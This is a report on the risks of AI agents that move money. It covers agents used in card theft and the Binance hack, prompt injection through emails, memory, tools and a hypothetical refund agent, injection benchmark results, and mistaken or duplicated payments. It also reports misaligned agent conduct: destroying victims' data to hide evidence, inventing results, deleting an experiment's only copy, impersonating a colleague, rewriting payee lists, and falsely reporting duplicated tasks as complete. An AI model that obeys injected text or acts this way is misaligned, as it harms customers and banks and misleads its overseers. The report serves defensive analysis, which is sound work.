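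Some details are less certain because Gambit relied partly on the agents' own reports of what they had done, although it checked many of them against stolen data and infected websites. Sources also differ on how many shops had skimmers, hidden code that copies card details as customers type them. Sela's summary gives five companies, while Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, reports 19 of the named victims and more than 100 other websites. In at least one case, the agents destroyed a victim's data while hiding evidence of their activity. A thief who only wants card numbers has little reason to do that, so even an obedient agent can do damage that its user may not have planned.

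In November, agents broke into three payment processors, companies that pass card payments between shops and banks. Two of the same open-source tools helped them steal 737,793 card numbers, according to SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026). The firms were a Spanish payment platform, a British payment gateway and a payment company serving Russia, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). Just over half of the cards had not expired, and about a quarter came with the security codes that many online shops ask for.

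The attacker had scanned 26 payment and affiliate companies between 17 and 25 November. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that agents also extracted the card data. It had not seen the cards offered for sale, but the attacker had already put the data in a format that card-selling sites use. SOCRadar has not linked the attack to any known group. Anyone can download the tools, so their use in both campaigns is weak evidence that the same person was responsible.

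### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They moved most of it in about 20 minutes, across ten blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers. These figures come from the analysis company TRM, quoted in Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Anyone who took half an hour to notice something odd would have been too late to stop most of the transfers.

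The hackers spent months preparing the theft. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that in June a Binance engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. The security team detected it and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned a lot about the engineer and the other developers. They later used fake job interviews and Binance's own internal AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. Binance says they also used an advanced method of authorising transactions.

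Binance and its partners froze roughly $3 billion of the affected assets. Binance also said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance could have used its own money to do this, so the 98% figure does not measure how much it recovered from the thieves.

TRM attributed the attack with high confidence to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. Chainalysis, another analysis company, thought the group was probably responsible. Binance also blamed North Korean hackers, but North Korea denies responsibility.

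AI's contribution is harder to determine. Fake recruiters and malicious downloads are old methods, and TRM found similarities with earlier North Korean thefts, so the hijacked AI tools may have been one of the few new elements. But it is unclear whether the hackers could have reached the wallet engineers without those tools.

The case is also a reason for banks to include internal AI tools in the inventory, even those that cannot move money. A tool that staff trust can help an intruder reach someone who can move money. A review limited to agents with payment permissions might miss such a tool.

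### Finding flaws faster, and what still stops attackers

Several of the largest American banks have also tested the kind of model they fear attackers will use. They took part in early testing of Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models for finding and exploiting security weaknesses. Mills reports that the aim was to understand and prepare for attacks but gives no results. The tests are therefore evidence that banks took the threat seriously, but we can't tell from them how many flaws the models could find in a bank's own software, or how many of those an attacker could use.

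Other cases provide stronger public evidence that AI can find serious flaws. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw on their way to Hugging Face. In October, security researchers used AI to find major weaknesses in a programming language that runs millions of websites. Mills calls this one of the most consequential security discoveries yet made with AI. A bank may depend on such software without having written any of it, and then it has to wait for someone else to fix it.

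Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems first, but they also have to repair them. A bank has to test each repair and install it on every affected system without interrupting payments. An attacker needs only one system the bank has missed. If a bank doubles the number of flaws it finds each month without speeding up its repairs, it will have a longer list of known weaknesses and be little safer.

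Concern about Mythos was part of the background to the FSB's draft guidance in June, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters. In the draft, the FSB asks firms to include AI-related attacks in their security tests and exercises, share information about threats and use AI tools to defend themselves. These practices are voluntary, but Linklaters expects supervisors may use them as a benchmark when checking whether firms meet existing obligations.

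Standard security practices can still stop some of these attacks. ThreatRoundup describes the way into the payment processors in November as "nothing exotic", and the first flaw it names is React2Shell, which was made public with a patch in December 2025. Standard practices would also have removed the exposed credentials that OpenAI's agents used. They could not have patched the flaw in OpenAI's software store, because it was unknown, but stricter separation between systems might have limited what the agents reached afterwards.

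An agent's speed matters even when its methods are old. A bank that patches its software once a month could once hope that attackers would take longer than that to reach it. In September, the card thief's agents launched 105 attack projects in six days, so a bank with a known flaw now has less reason to count on that delay.

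## Hidden instructions in the material an agent reads

A stranger can sometimes get data from an agent just by asking, but can also write a message that changes what the agent is trying to do. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent treats text in its input as an instruction.

### Why a language model has no firm boundary

Most software can keep commands apart from data. To look up a customer by name, a well-written bank website sends the database the command and the name separately, so nothing the customer types can become a command. A language model has no such separation, because the bank's instructions, the customer's email and the results of tool calls all reach it in one block of text. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, calls this "control-data confusion".

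Special markers in the block show where the bank's instructions end and a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give the bank's instructions more weight. But the model only learns this as a tendency, and nothing in the program enforces it. Attackers can also exploit the markers, and *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, 2026) describes an automated way to do so. Vendors confirmed more than 70 vulnerabilities found in commercial products during the research.

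An agent can't ignore every request in the material it reads, because acting on such requests is often its job. A customer who tells her agent to pay the attached invoice wants it to use the account number and amount on the invoice, but not to follow an instruction at the bottom to make a second payment. The payment details and that instruction are text in the same file, and the agent has to judge which she meant to authorise.

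### A hostile email to the refund agent

Suppose an attacker emails a bank's AI refund agent. The email starts with an ordinary complaint about being charged twice for a £40 purchase. Below that, in tiny white text that a person would not notice, he adds a fake note from the bank's refunds team. The note says that staff have already approved the case and that the money should go to an account at another bank.

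The software that prepares the email for the model strips out colours and font sizes, so the hidden paragraph looks like the rest. The model requests the account's transactions and finds only one charge. If it ignores the hidden paragraph, it tells the sender there was only one charge and pays nothing. If it treats the hidden paragraph as a message from the bank, it may skip the remaining checks and request a refund to the attacker's account. The payment software confirms that the amount is below £500 and that the agent's key is valid, then sends the money by instant transfer, which the bank can't reverse.

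The limit caps each refund at £500, but emails cost almost nothing to send. If one in a hundred produced a £500 refund, a thousand emails would earn the attacker £5,000.

The same text could appear in an invoice, or on a shop's web page that the agent opens to check the returns policy. A payment reference holds only a few words, so a convincing story is harder to fit there, although an attacker could spread one over several small payments.

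### What each kind of attack needs

| Attack | Where the text or code enters | What the attacker needs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The attacker's own conversation with the agent | A way to talk to it, such as a chat window or a customer login | Usually one conversation |
| Indirect injection | An email, file, web page or record that the agent reads while working for someone else | A place to leave text that the agent will read | Usually one task |
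| Memory poisoning | The agent's stored notes | Access to the notes, or an injection that gets the agent to write one | Until someone deletes the note |
| Compromised tool | A tool's description, code or results | Control of the tool or its supplier, or someone at the bank who installs a malicious one | Until the bank repairs or removes the tool |

Indirect injection is the most worrying kind for a bank because the attacker needs so little access. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, the attacker never has to reach the channel between the user and the agent. The hypothetical refund email is a borderline case because anyone can use the refunds address both to make a request and to leave text for the agent. The attack would be clearly indirect if an honest customer forwarded a shop's invoice that contained the hidden paragraph.

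Memory poisoning can do damage even when the agent recognises the attack. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted hostile text in the files that agents load at the start of a session, with ten trials of each attack. In one test, the text was a rule to always recommend a particular credit card when answering questions about money. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the rule as a likely injection and refused to follow it, but left it to the user to delete, so the rule was still there in later sessions. In another test, GPT-5.2 never made the unauthorised tool call that the attack was designed to trigger, so it would get a perfect score if only harmful actions were counted. But it moved the hostile text to a different file without recognising it as malicious, and another agent might load that file later.

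A compromised tool can mislead the model or bypass it. The model reads a written description of each tool, so a malicious description can carry an injection even if the agent never calls that tool. A tool can also accept a correct request to pay one account and send the money to another. Training the model would not prevent this, because its request was correct. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of security in commerce between agents, warn that a malicious add-on could drain an agent's digital wallet. They identify the Model Context Protocol as the main way that financial agents reach market data and place trades, so a flaw in one widely used connection could affect many firms.

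### AgentDojo and the models of 2024

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of these attacks and consists of a set of simulated workplaces. Its banking part has 11 tools and 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill from a file. It also has nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Combining every task with every goal gives 144 banking cases, and the other three parts, which cover office work, Slack messages and travel, bring the total to 629.

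In each case, the agent works on the user's task and encounters the attacker's text in a tool's output. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts, inboxes and bookings to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it was achieved. An attack doesn't count as successful if the model writes about making a payment but never makes it.

The main attack was a crude message that posed as the user and asked the agent to do something else first. It succeeded in 47.7% of the 629 cases against GPT-4o and 11.3% against Claude 3 Opus. The attacks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed, from 69% to 50%. Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, about 1%, but it completed only a quarter of the ordinary tasks and may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions either.

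### Results on 2026 models

That attack now rarely works. *aiAuthZ* (2026) repeated it on two current models, using 20 banking cases for each and no added defence, and it never succeeded. With so few cases, however, an attack with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all 20 times about one time in eight.

Part of the improvement depends on what the attacker asks for. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *On Task, Off Track* that models had become good at rejecting requests unrelated to the user's task but might still accept small changes to the task itself. In one of their banking examples, the agent should set up a recurring payment of 50, and the injected text keeps the recipient but raises the amount to 51. They tested seven models on AgentDojo and counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked.

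| Model | AgentDojo's original attacker goals | Incorrect change to the task | Harmful change to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

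GPT-5.6 Sol looks about as safe as Claude Opus 5 in the first column but more than four times as vulnerable in the second. A bank that compared them only on AgentDojo's original goals would miss this difference.

The columns aren't perfectly comparable. For the original goals, the test checks the final state of the simulated accounts, while for most of the altered tasks, making the wrong tool call is enough. This may explain some of the gap. The rates also ignore how much money an attack takes, so an overpayment of 1 counts as much as an emptied account. On the other hand, Gong and colleagues wrote the attacks in advance and did not tailor them to any model, whereas a determined thief would. They finished testing before 27 September 2026, so newer models may do better.

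Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and reported that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The success rate was 26.3% against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

People can invent attacks that a fixed list leaves out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's reply. Every model failed, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, which a thief who emails a bank usually can't.

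The success rate of a single attack can make an agent look safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate is lower, which suggests that some situations are much harder to exploit than others, but it is still far too high for an agent that strangers can email repeatedly.

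Attackers succeed even more often when they learn from failed attempts. *IterInject* (2026) used a program that rewrote its attack after each failure, and tested it on 248 cases from InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark than AgentDojo. The starting attack worked in one to eight cases, depending on the model. With rewriting, it worked in 86 cases against GLM-5.1 and 237 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers trained an attacking model against GPT-5.6 Terra, and its success rate within ten attempts rose from 6.1% to 45.0%. The same attacker's success rate was only 7.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers couldn't afford to train it against that model, which a well-funded criminal group might be able to do.

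Zeng and colleagues report a much higher figure in their survey, an average success rate of about 71.9% for AutoHijacker. In this 2025 attack, a language model writes injections, checks whether they worked and stores what it learned for the next target. They identify the targets only as "commercial agents" and don't name the underlying models. They argue that the method would transfer to financial work such as summarising reports and checking identity documents, but report no test of it on a bank's agent. The figure is evidence that an automated attacker could defeat some commercial agents in 2025, but it doesn't measure the chance that an injection will work on a bank's agent today.

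### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that the usual view of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data is too narrow. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. If the claim about approval is true, the agent should pay. A defence that looks for hidden instructions won't detect the claim, because it isn't an instruction.

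Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose treating prompt injection as a failure of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether it is right to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. They extend the theory from sharing information to any action an agent takes. An attacker succeeds by giving the agent false information about one of these factors, such as a forged approval, that would make the action right if it were true.

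Their impossibility argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent, even after every check it can make. In one, the approval is real, and in the other, an attacker has forged it. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, *q*, in both. It carries out the attack with probability *q* and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *q*. These error rates always add up to one, so lowering either raises the other. An agent that pays 90% of genuine claims will also pay 90% of forged ones, and cutting the payment rate on forged claims to 10% would mean turning away 90% of honest customers. A more intelligent model would face the same trade-off, because it would still lack the information needed to tell the two situations apart.

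Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose user had asked it only to read messages. They counted an attack as successful if the assistant sent an email. In 150 scenarios, ordinary emails that claimed authority worked 0.67% of the time. A second model then rewrote the emails after each failure, with up to 45 attempts per scenario, and succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant accepted as genuine. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, so a thief could practise on one model and attack another. However, the attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions, and sending an unwanted email is easier than getting a payment past a bank's other checks.

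The argument assumes that some important claims remain impossible to check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof doesn't show that every agent will face such a pair of situations. The best reply is therefore to check the claim or ask the person who supposedly made it. A bank is unusually well placed to do this, because its own records show whether a shop charged twice and who owns an account, and it can ask a customer to confirm a request in its app. In the invented example of the refund agent, a forged note from the refunds team should fail if the agent looks for approvals only in the bank's case system, where outsiders can't write.

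Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that each check covers only some claims, and attackers can keep inventing others. They are right about claims such as "the parcel never arrived", which the bank may be unable to verify. But a human clerk also has to choose between paying some liars and refusing some honest people, and banks already accept some refund fraud. The argument is a good reason not to wait for a model that is never deceived, but it doesn't show how many of a bank's decisions depend on claims it can't check. For refunds of double charges, the number could be small.

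### What the defences cost

Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions, filter the text before the model reads it, or design the agent so that untrusted text can't choose its actions. Researchers have measured how much some of these defences reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, though the tests differ too much for a strict ranking.

| Defence and test | Effect on attacks | Effect on completed tasks |
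|---|---|---|
| Training: SecAlign on an email assistant (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | Replies sent without the user's permission rose from 54.0% to 88.2% | Replies the user had authorised rose from 97.7% to 99.8% |
| Filter: PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro (*AutoDojo*) | Standard attacks fell from below 10% to zero | Fell from 89.5% to 54.4% |
| Design: GPT-4o chooses its tools in advance (Debenedetti and colleagues) | Success fell to 7.5% | Rose from 50% to 56% under attack |
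| Design: list of approved payees, two 2026 models (*aiAuthZ*) | None succeeded with or without it | Fell from 100% to 80% |

Training probably explains most of the progress since 2024, and it doesn't have to make an agent less useful. But it can teach a model to recognise familiar attacks without improving its judgement. Meta trained SecAlign to resist injections, and AgentDojo's original attack goals now rarely succeed against it. Yet in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, when an email claimed authority, SecAlign was more likely than the model it was trained from to send a reply its user hadn't authorised. When the researchers asked both models to flag suspicious emails, SecAlign flagged only 54.6% of the injections, compared with 89.8% for the original model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, also concludes that training models to rank instructions by source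 reduces the risk without removing it.

Filters are easy to add to an existing agent, but their false alarms block legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that PIGuard stopped every standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro but also kept the agent from completing more than a third of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded in 13.2% of banking cases. If the invented bank's refund agent lost the same share of tasks, staff would have to take over roughly 700 more requests a day. Filters also do badly when an attack sounds like normal business. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two of Meta's filters pairs of emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed authority, and the filters did about as well as chance at telling them apart.

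The third approach limits what an attacker can do after deceiving the agent. In the simplest version, the agent reads the user's request and chooses its tools before it sees any outside text. An agent that only needs to summarise emails then has no payment tool for an attacker to use. This fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. It also fails when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of AgentDojo's cases. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice needs the payment tool.

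More elaborate designs use two models. One plans the steps from trusted instructions alone, and the other reads the untrusted material and can return only specific items, such as an amount or a date. An email could then no longer add a step to the refund agent's work, but it could still supply a false amount or account, so the payment software would have to check both against the bank's records. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes this kind of isolation as effective but notes that it makes the software more complex and limits the agent's ability to combine information from different sources.

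A list of approved payees is stricter. In *aiAuthZ*, it blocked seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes. The share of tasks completed fell to 80% because the list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which the small test counted several times. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how often a list would block legitimate payments at a real bank. A bank could block fewer of them by asking the customer to confirm each new payee.

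Giving the agent a narrower job also helps. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user fully specified the request. Clear limits helped even without an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads that mixed a permitted internal task with an outside message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases, but never did so once it was instructed that external communication needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%, so a bank that relied on it alone would still have an agent that sometimes wrote to outsiders without permission.

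## Payments and trades that nobody intended

An agent can make a payment that nobody wanted even when no one has stolen a password or planted an instruction. It uses its own valid credentials and does roughly the job someone gave it. Fraud checks are poorly suited to catching such payments because no fraudster is involved. Two industry leaders quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) say banks also did not design their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

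### Vague requests

Suppose a customer writes to the invented refund agent, "They sent the wrong lamp, please refund it." Her account shows two payments to the same shop, £40 in March and £45 in April. The agent picks the later one and refunds £45 for a lamp she was happy with. Every tool call is valid, so the payment software accepts the refund. The FSB lists misunderstanding an unclear prompt and carrying out the wrong task among the operational risks of agents. Asking the customer which lamp she meant would have prevented the mistake, but the model must first detect that her message could refer to either one.

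The bank's own instructions can be just as vague. "Refund duplicate charges promptly" leaves unclear whether two identical train fares on the same morning are a duplicate charge or one passenger also paying for a friend. An ambiguous standing instruction affects more refunds than one customer's ambiguous email, because it applies to every similar case until someone rewrites it.

### A false fact in the middle of a task

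One of the best-documented mistaken payments by an agent began with a software crash. In February 2026, Nik Pash was running an agent named Lobstar Wilde, which had a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000. Strangers had created a cryptocurrency token in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent had started regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money online.

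Pash, posting as pashpashpash, explained the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A tool call with too long a name made the agent's conversation impossible to load, so Pash started a new one. The agent still had its files, but its knowledge of the 52 million tokens existed only in the lost conversation. Pash told it to read its old messages, which restored its habit of giving tokens away but did not show it how many it held. A stranger then asked for about $320. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them all.

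The balance was accurate, but the agent was wrong about where the tokens had come from. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have exposed the mistake. Early reports gave a different explanation. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) described a technical error that sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens. Pash's account fits better, because the transfer emptied the agent's holdings of the token, and such an error would have matched the exact balance only by coincidence. But Pash built the agent, and SolanaFloor, a news site that gives the same explanation, relies on Pash's account.

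Agents often have the evidence they need to correct a false belief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on general research questions. The first error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Lobstar Wilde had such evidence too, because $300 could not have bought tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The study is limited by its use of an AI model to do the labelling. It also sampled only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time.

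### Paying twice after a timeout

Sometimes a payment goes wrong because the agent never learns that it worked. Suppose the refund agent asks the payment software to send £40 and gets no answer. The request may never have arrived, the payment may still be in progress, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. The agent can't tell which of these happened, so if it tries again it may pay the customer twice.

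Programmers were already preventing duplicate payments long before AI agents by attaching an idempotency key to each request. The key is a unique label for one intended payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the payment system returns the first result and doesn't pay again.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents cope with and without keys. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, made requests fail in various ways, and kept a ledger of what actually happened. Nine recent models made 25,930 attempts at tasks. When a request succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models nearly always checked before retrying, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the first request was still in progress, duplicates occurred in 56% of cases. Typically the agent checked, found no sign of the action and sent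 a second request before the first one completed. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of cases, and no error message prompted the agent to check.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. If one request never arrived and another will complete in an hour, every check during that hour gives the same result for both. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually resend the first request. If it does so within the hour, it will also resend the second, and that action will happen twice. Waiting fully solves the problem only if someone knows the longest possible delay. In tests with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of cases.

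Keys worked much better. When Li made every service accept them, agents attached them in 98% of cases, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

The worst figures therefore apply mainly to services without keys. Li's billing service accepted keys for charges from the start, and it was designed so that repeating a refund did no harm. A bank whose older payment software ignores keys could see rates closer to the worst figures. Li caused the failures deliberately, so the rates measure what agents do after a timeout, not how often timeouts happen.

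The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action, so their reports were little use for finding duplicates. A bank needs to compare its ledger with its refund cases to find double payments.

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only if the retry uses the same key, and a language model writes each request anew. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a way to calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time period. If the model reworded the payment reference and software then recalculated the key, the key would be different, and the payment system would treat the retry as a new payment.

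A model can also choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other OpenAI models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The tasks involved software and no money. A bank can avoid the problem if ordinary code, rather than the model, issues one key per refund case and attaches it to every attempt.

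Restoring an agent after a crash creates a similar danger. Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. The saved copy may date from before the payment, and restoring it doesn't reverse the payment.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a system scores well without achieving its goal, can start in training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If a made-up answer passes the same check as a real one, training can reward making things up. The problem can also appear in use, when an agent finds a shortcut to its target.

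A bank might use an agent to make two ledgers match. If a £10,000 payment appeared in one ledger but not the other, the bank would want the agent to find out why. The agent could instead add a £10,000 correcting entry. The ledgers would then match and the nightly check would pass, but the money would still be missing.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports shortcuts of this kind in a study of 2,518 agent runs on software, computer and science tasks. In one run that counted as solved, the agent had invented a result instead of computing it. In another, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion did help with the task, so it is not quite reward hacking, but the scoring took no account of what the agent destroyed. A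 bank that judges its agents only by whether they complete tasks would miss both problems.

Agents also take strange steps that gain them nothing. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. The agent was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Similarly, if an invoice named a company that wasn't on a bank's list of payees, an agent with permission to edit the list could rename an existing payee to match. The payment would then go to the wrong company.

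Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that unexpected actions in pursuit of a goal can be hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound as the agent keeps working. Changing the agent's target may only lead it to a different shortcut. If the invented bank rewarded its refund agent for keeping refunds low instead of for closing complaints, the agent could score well by rejecting valid claims.

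### How small errors add up

Even an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 200-step task without an error only about 82% of the time, if errors are independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for this chance as *p*^*t*, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right and *t* is the number of steps.

The same formula gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing about 690 steps without an error. For a 99% chance, which is closer to what a bank would want, the limit is about ten steps. Raising the accuracy to 99.99% extends the limit to about 100.

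The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant and that the agent never corrects itself, and neither assumption holds in general. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a simple running sum and found that accuracy fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's record of its earlier answers, the model made more mistakes later. Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this weakness.

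Real tasks produce runs of errors. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of this difference may be because hard tasks produce many errors anyway, so the ratio doesn't measure how much one error causes the next.

Clustering of an agent's errors has a mixed effect on a bank's losses. An agent that carries out 1,000 tasks of 200 steps each, and gets one step in a thousand wrong, makes 200 errors. These spoil about 181 tasks if they are independent and about 20 if they come in runs of ten, but each of those 20 tasks goes much further wrong before it ends.

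Agents sometimes recover from their mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' study, they still completed the task after their first mistake in 30.5% of runs, and they never detected that mistake in 38.5%. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Agents writing software often recovered from mistakes they had overlooked, because their environment gave them plenty of feedback. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but had less feedback, and they stayed stuck.

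Payment systems report some errors but not others. If the refund agent enters an account number that doesn't exist, the payment fails and the agent can try again. If it enters a real account that belongs to the wrong person, the system returns an ordinary reference number, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

### What the refund agent could lose

The table compares two ways the hypothetical refund agent, which issues 2,000 refunds a day, could fail. In the first, 0.1% of refunds are wrong, and the errors are independent. In the second, a shared fault makes every refund wrong for two hours.

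| Kind of error | Wrong refunds | Loss at the £40 average | Loss if every refund is £500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, over one day | 2 | £80 | £1,000 |
| Shared fault, over two hours | 500 | £20,000 | £250,000 |

Two wrong refunds a day is an average. About one day in seven would have none, and about one day in 19 would have five or more, with a maximum loss above £1,000. Even on a bad day, independent errors would cost far less than the shared fault could.

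A shared fault can arise when the supplier replaces the model or someone adds an ambiguous sentence to the agent's instructions. A slow payment system can also make hundreds of requests time out together, and each timeout could lead to a double refund. Or a tool might start returning prices in pence while the agent reads them as pounds. The £500 limit would then block a £40 refund sent as £4,000 but allow a £4 refund sent as £400.

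An annual error rate can hide whether errors are spread over the year or happen all at once. An agent that handles 500,000 requests over 250 working days could issue 500 wrong refunds by making two independent errors a day, or through a single two-hour fault in an otherwise perfect year. Both give an error rate of 0.1%, but in the second case all the wrong refunds go out in one morning.

Daily totals would not reveal every shared fault. A fault that sent £500 to each customer would raise payouts over the two hours from the usual £20,000 to £250,000, and someone would probably notice. But if the fault sent the right amounts to the wrong accounts, the total would look normal, and the fault might go unnoticed until customers complained.

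### What can be recovered

The cost of a mistake also depends on how the money moved.

| Type of payment | Can anyone reverse it? | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Often, through a dispute with the card issuer | Valid grounds, evidence and a deadline |
| Instant bank transfer | Rarely | The recipient's cooperation or a legal claim |
| Securities trade | Only if the exchange cancels it | A price that was clearly wrong and a quick request; otherwise, the price of trading back |
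| Cryptocurrency transfer | Usually nobody | The recipient's cooperation, or an exchange freezing the funds in time |

Card purchases offer the best chance of getting the money back. American Express' *What Is a Chargeback?* advises customers to try the merchant first, then dispute the charge with the card issuer, using receipts or messages as evidence. The time limit is often around 60 days from the statement date, according to U.S. Bank. A customer whose agent bought the wrong thing may struggle to dispute the purchase as unauthorised. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that American rules treat a card payment as authorised if whoever made it had even apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. The customer can still dispute goods that she didn't accept or that never arrived as agreed.

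*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) points out that a detailed record of an agent's spending may not help a user who never approved the purchase. Card disputes wouldn't help the hypothetical bank with its refund agent's mistakes either, because they protect buyers, and a mistaken refund isn't a purchase.

The customer has fewer options with an instant transfer. According to Goodwin, if she gave the agent her credentials, American law presumes that she authorised the transfer, even if the agent did something she never intended. Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares agents with Zelle, an American instant payment service whose fast, irreversible transfers led to years of disputes over who was responsible for scams.

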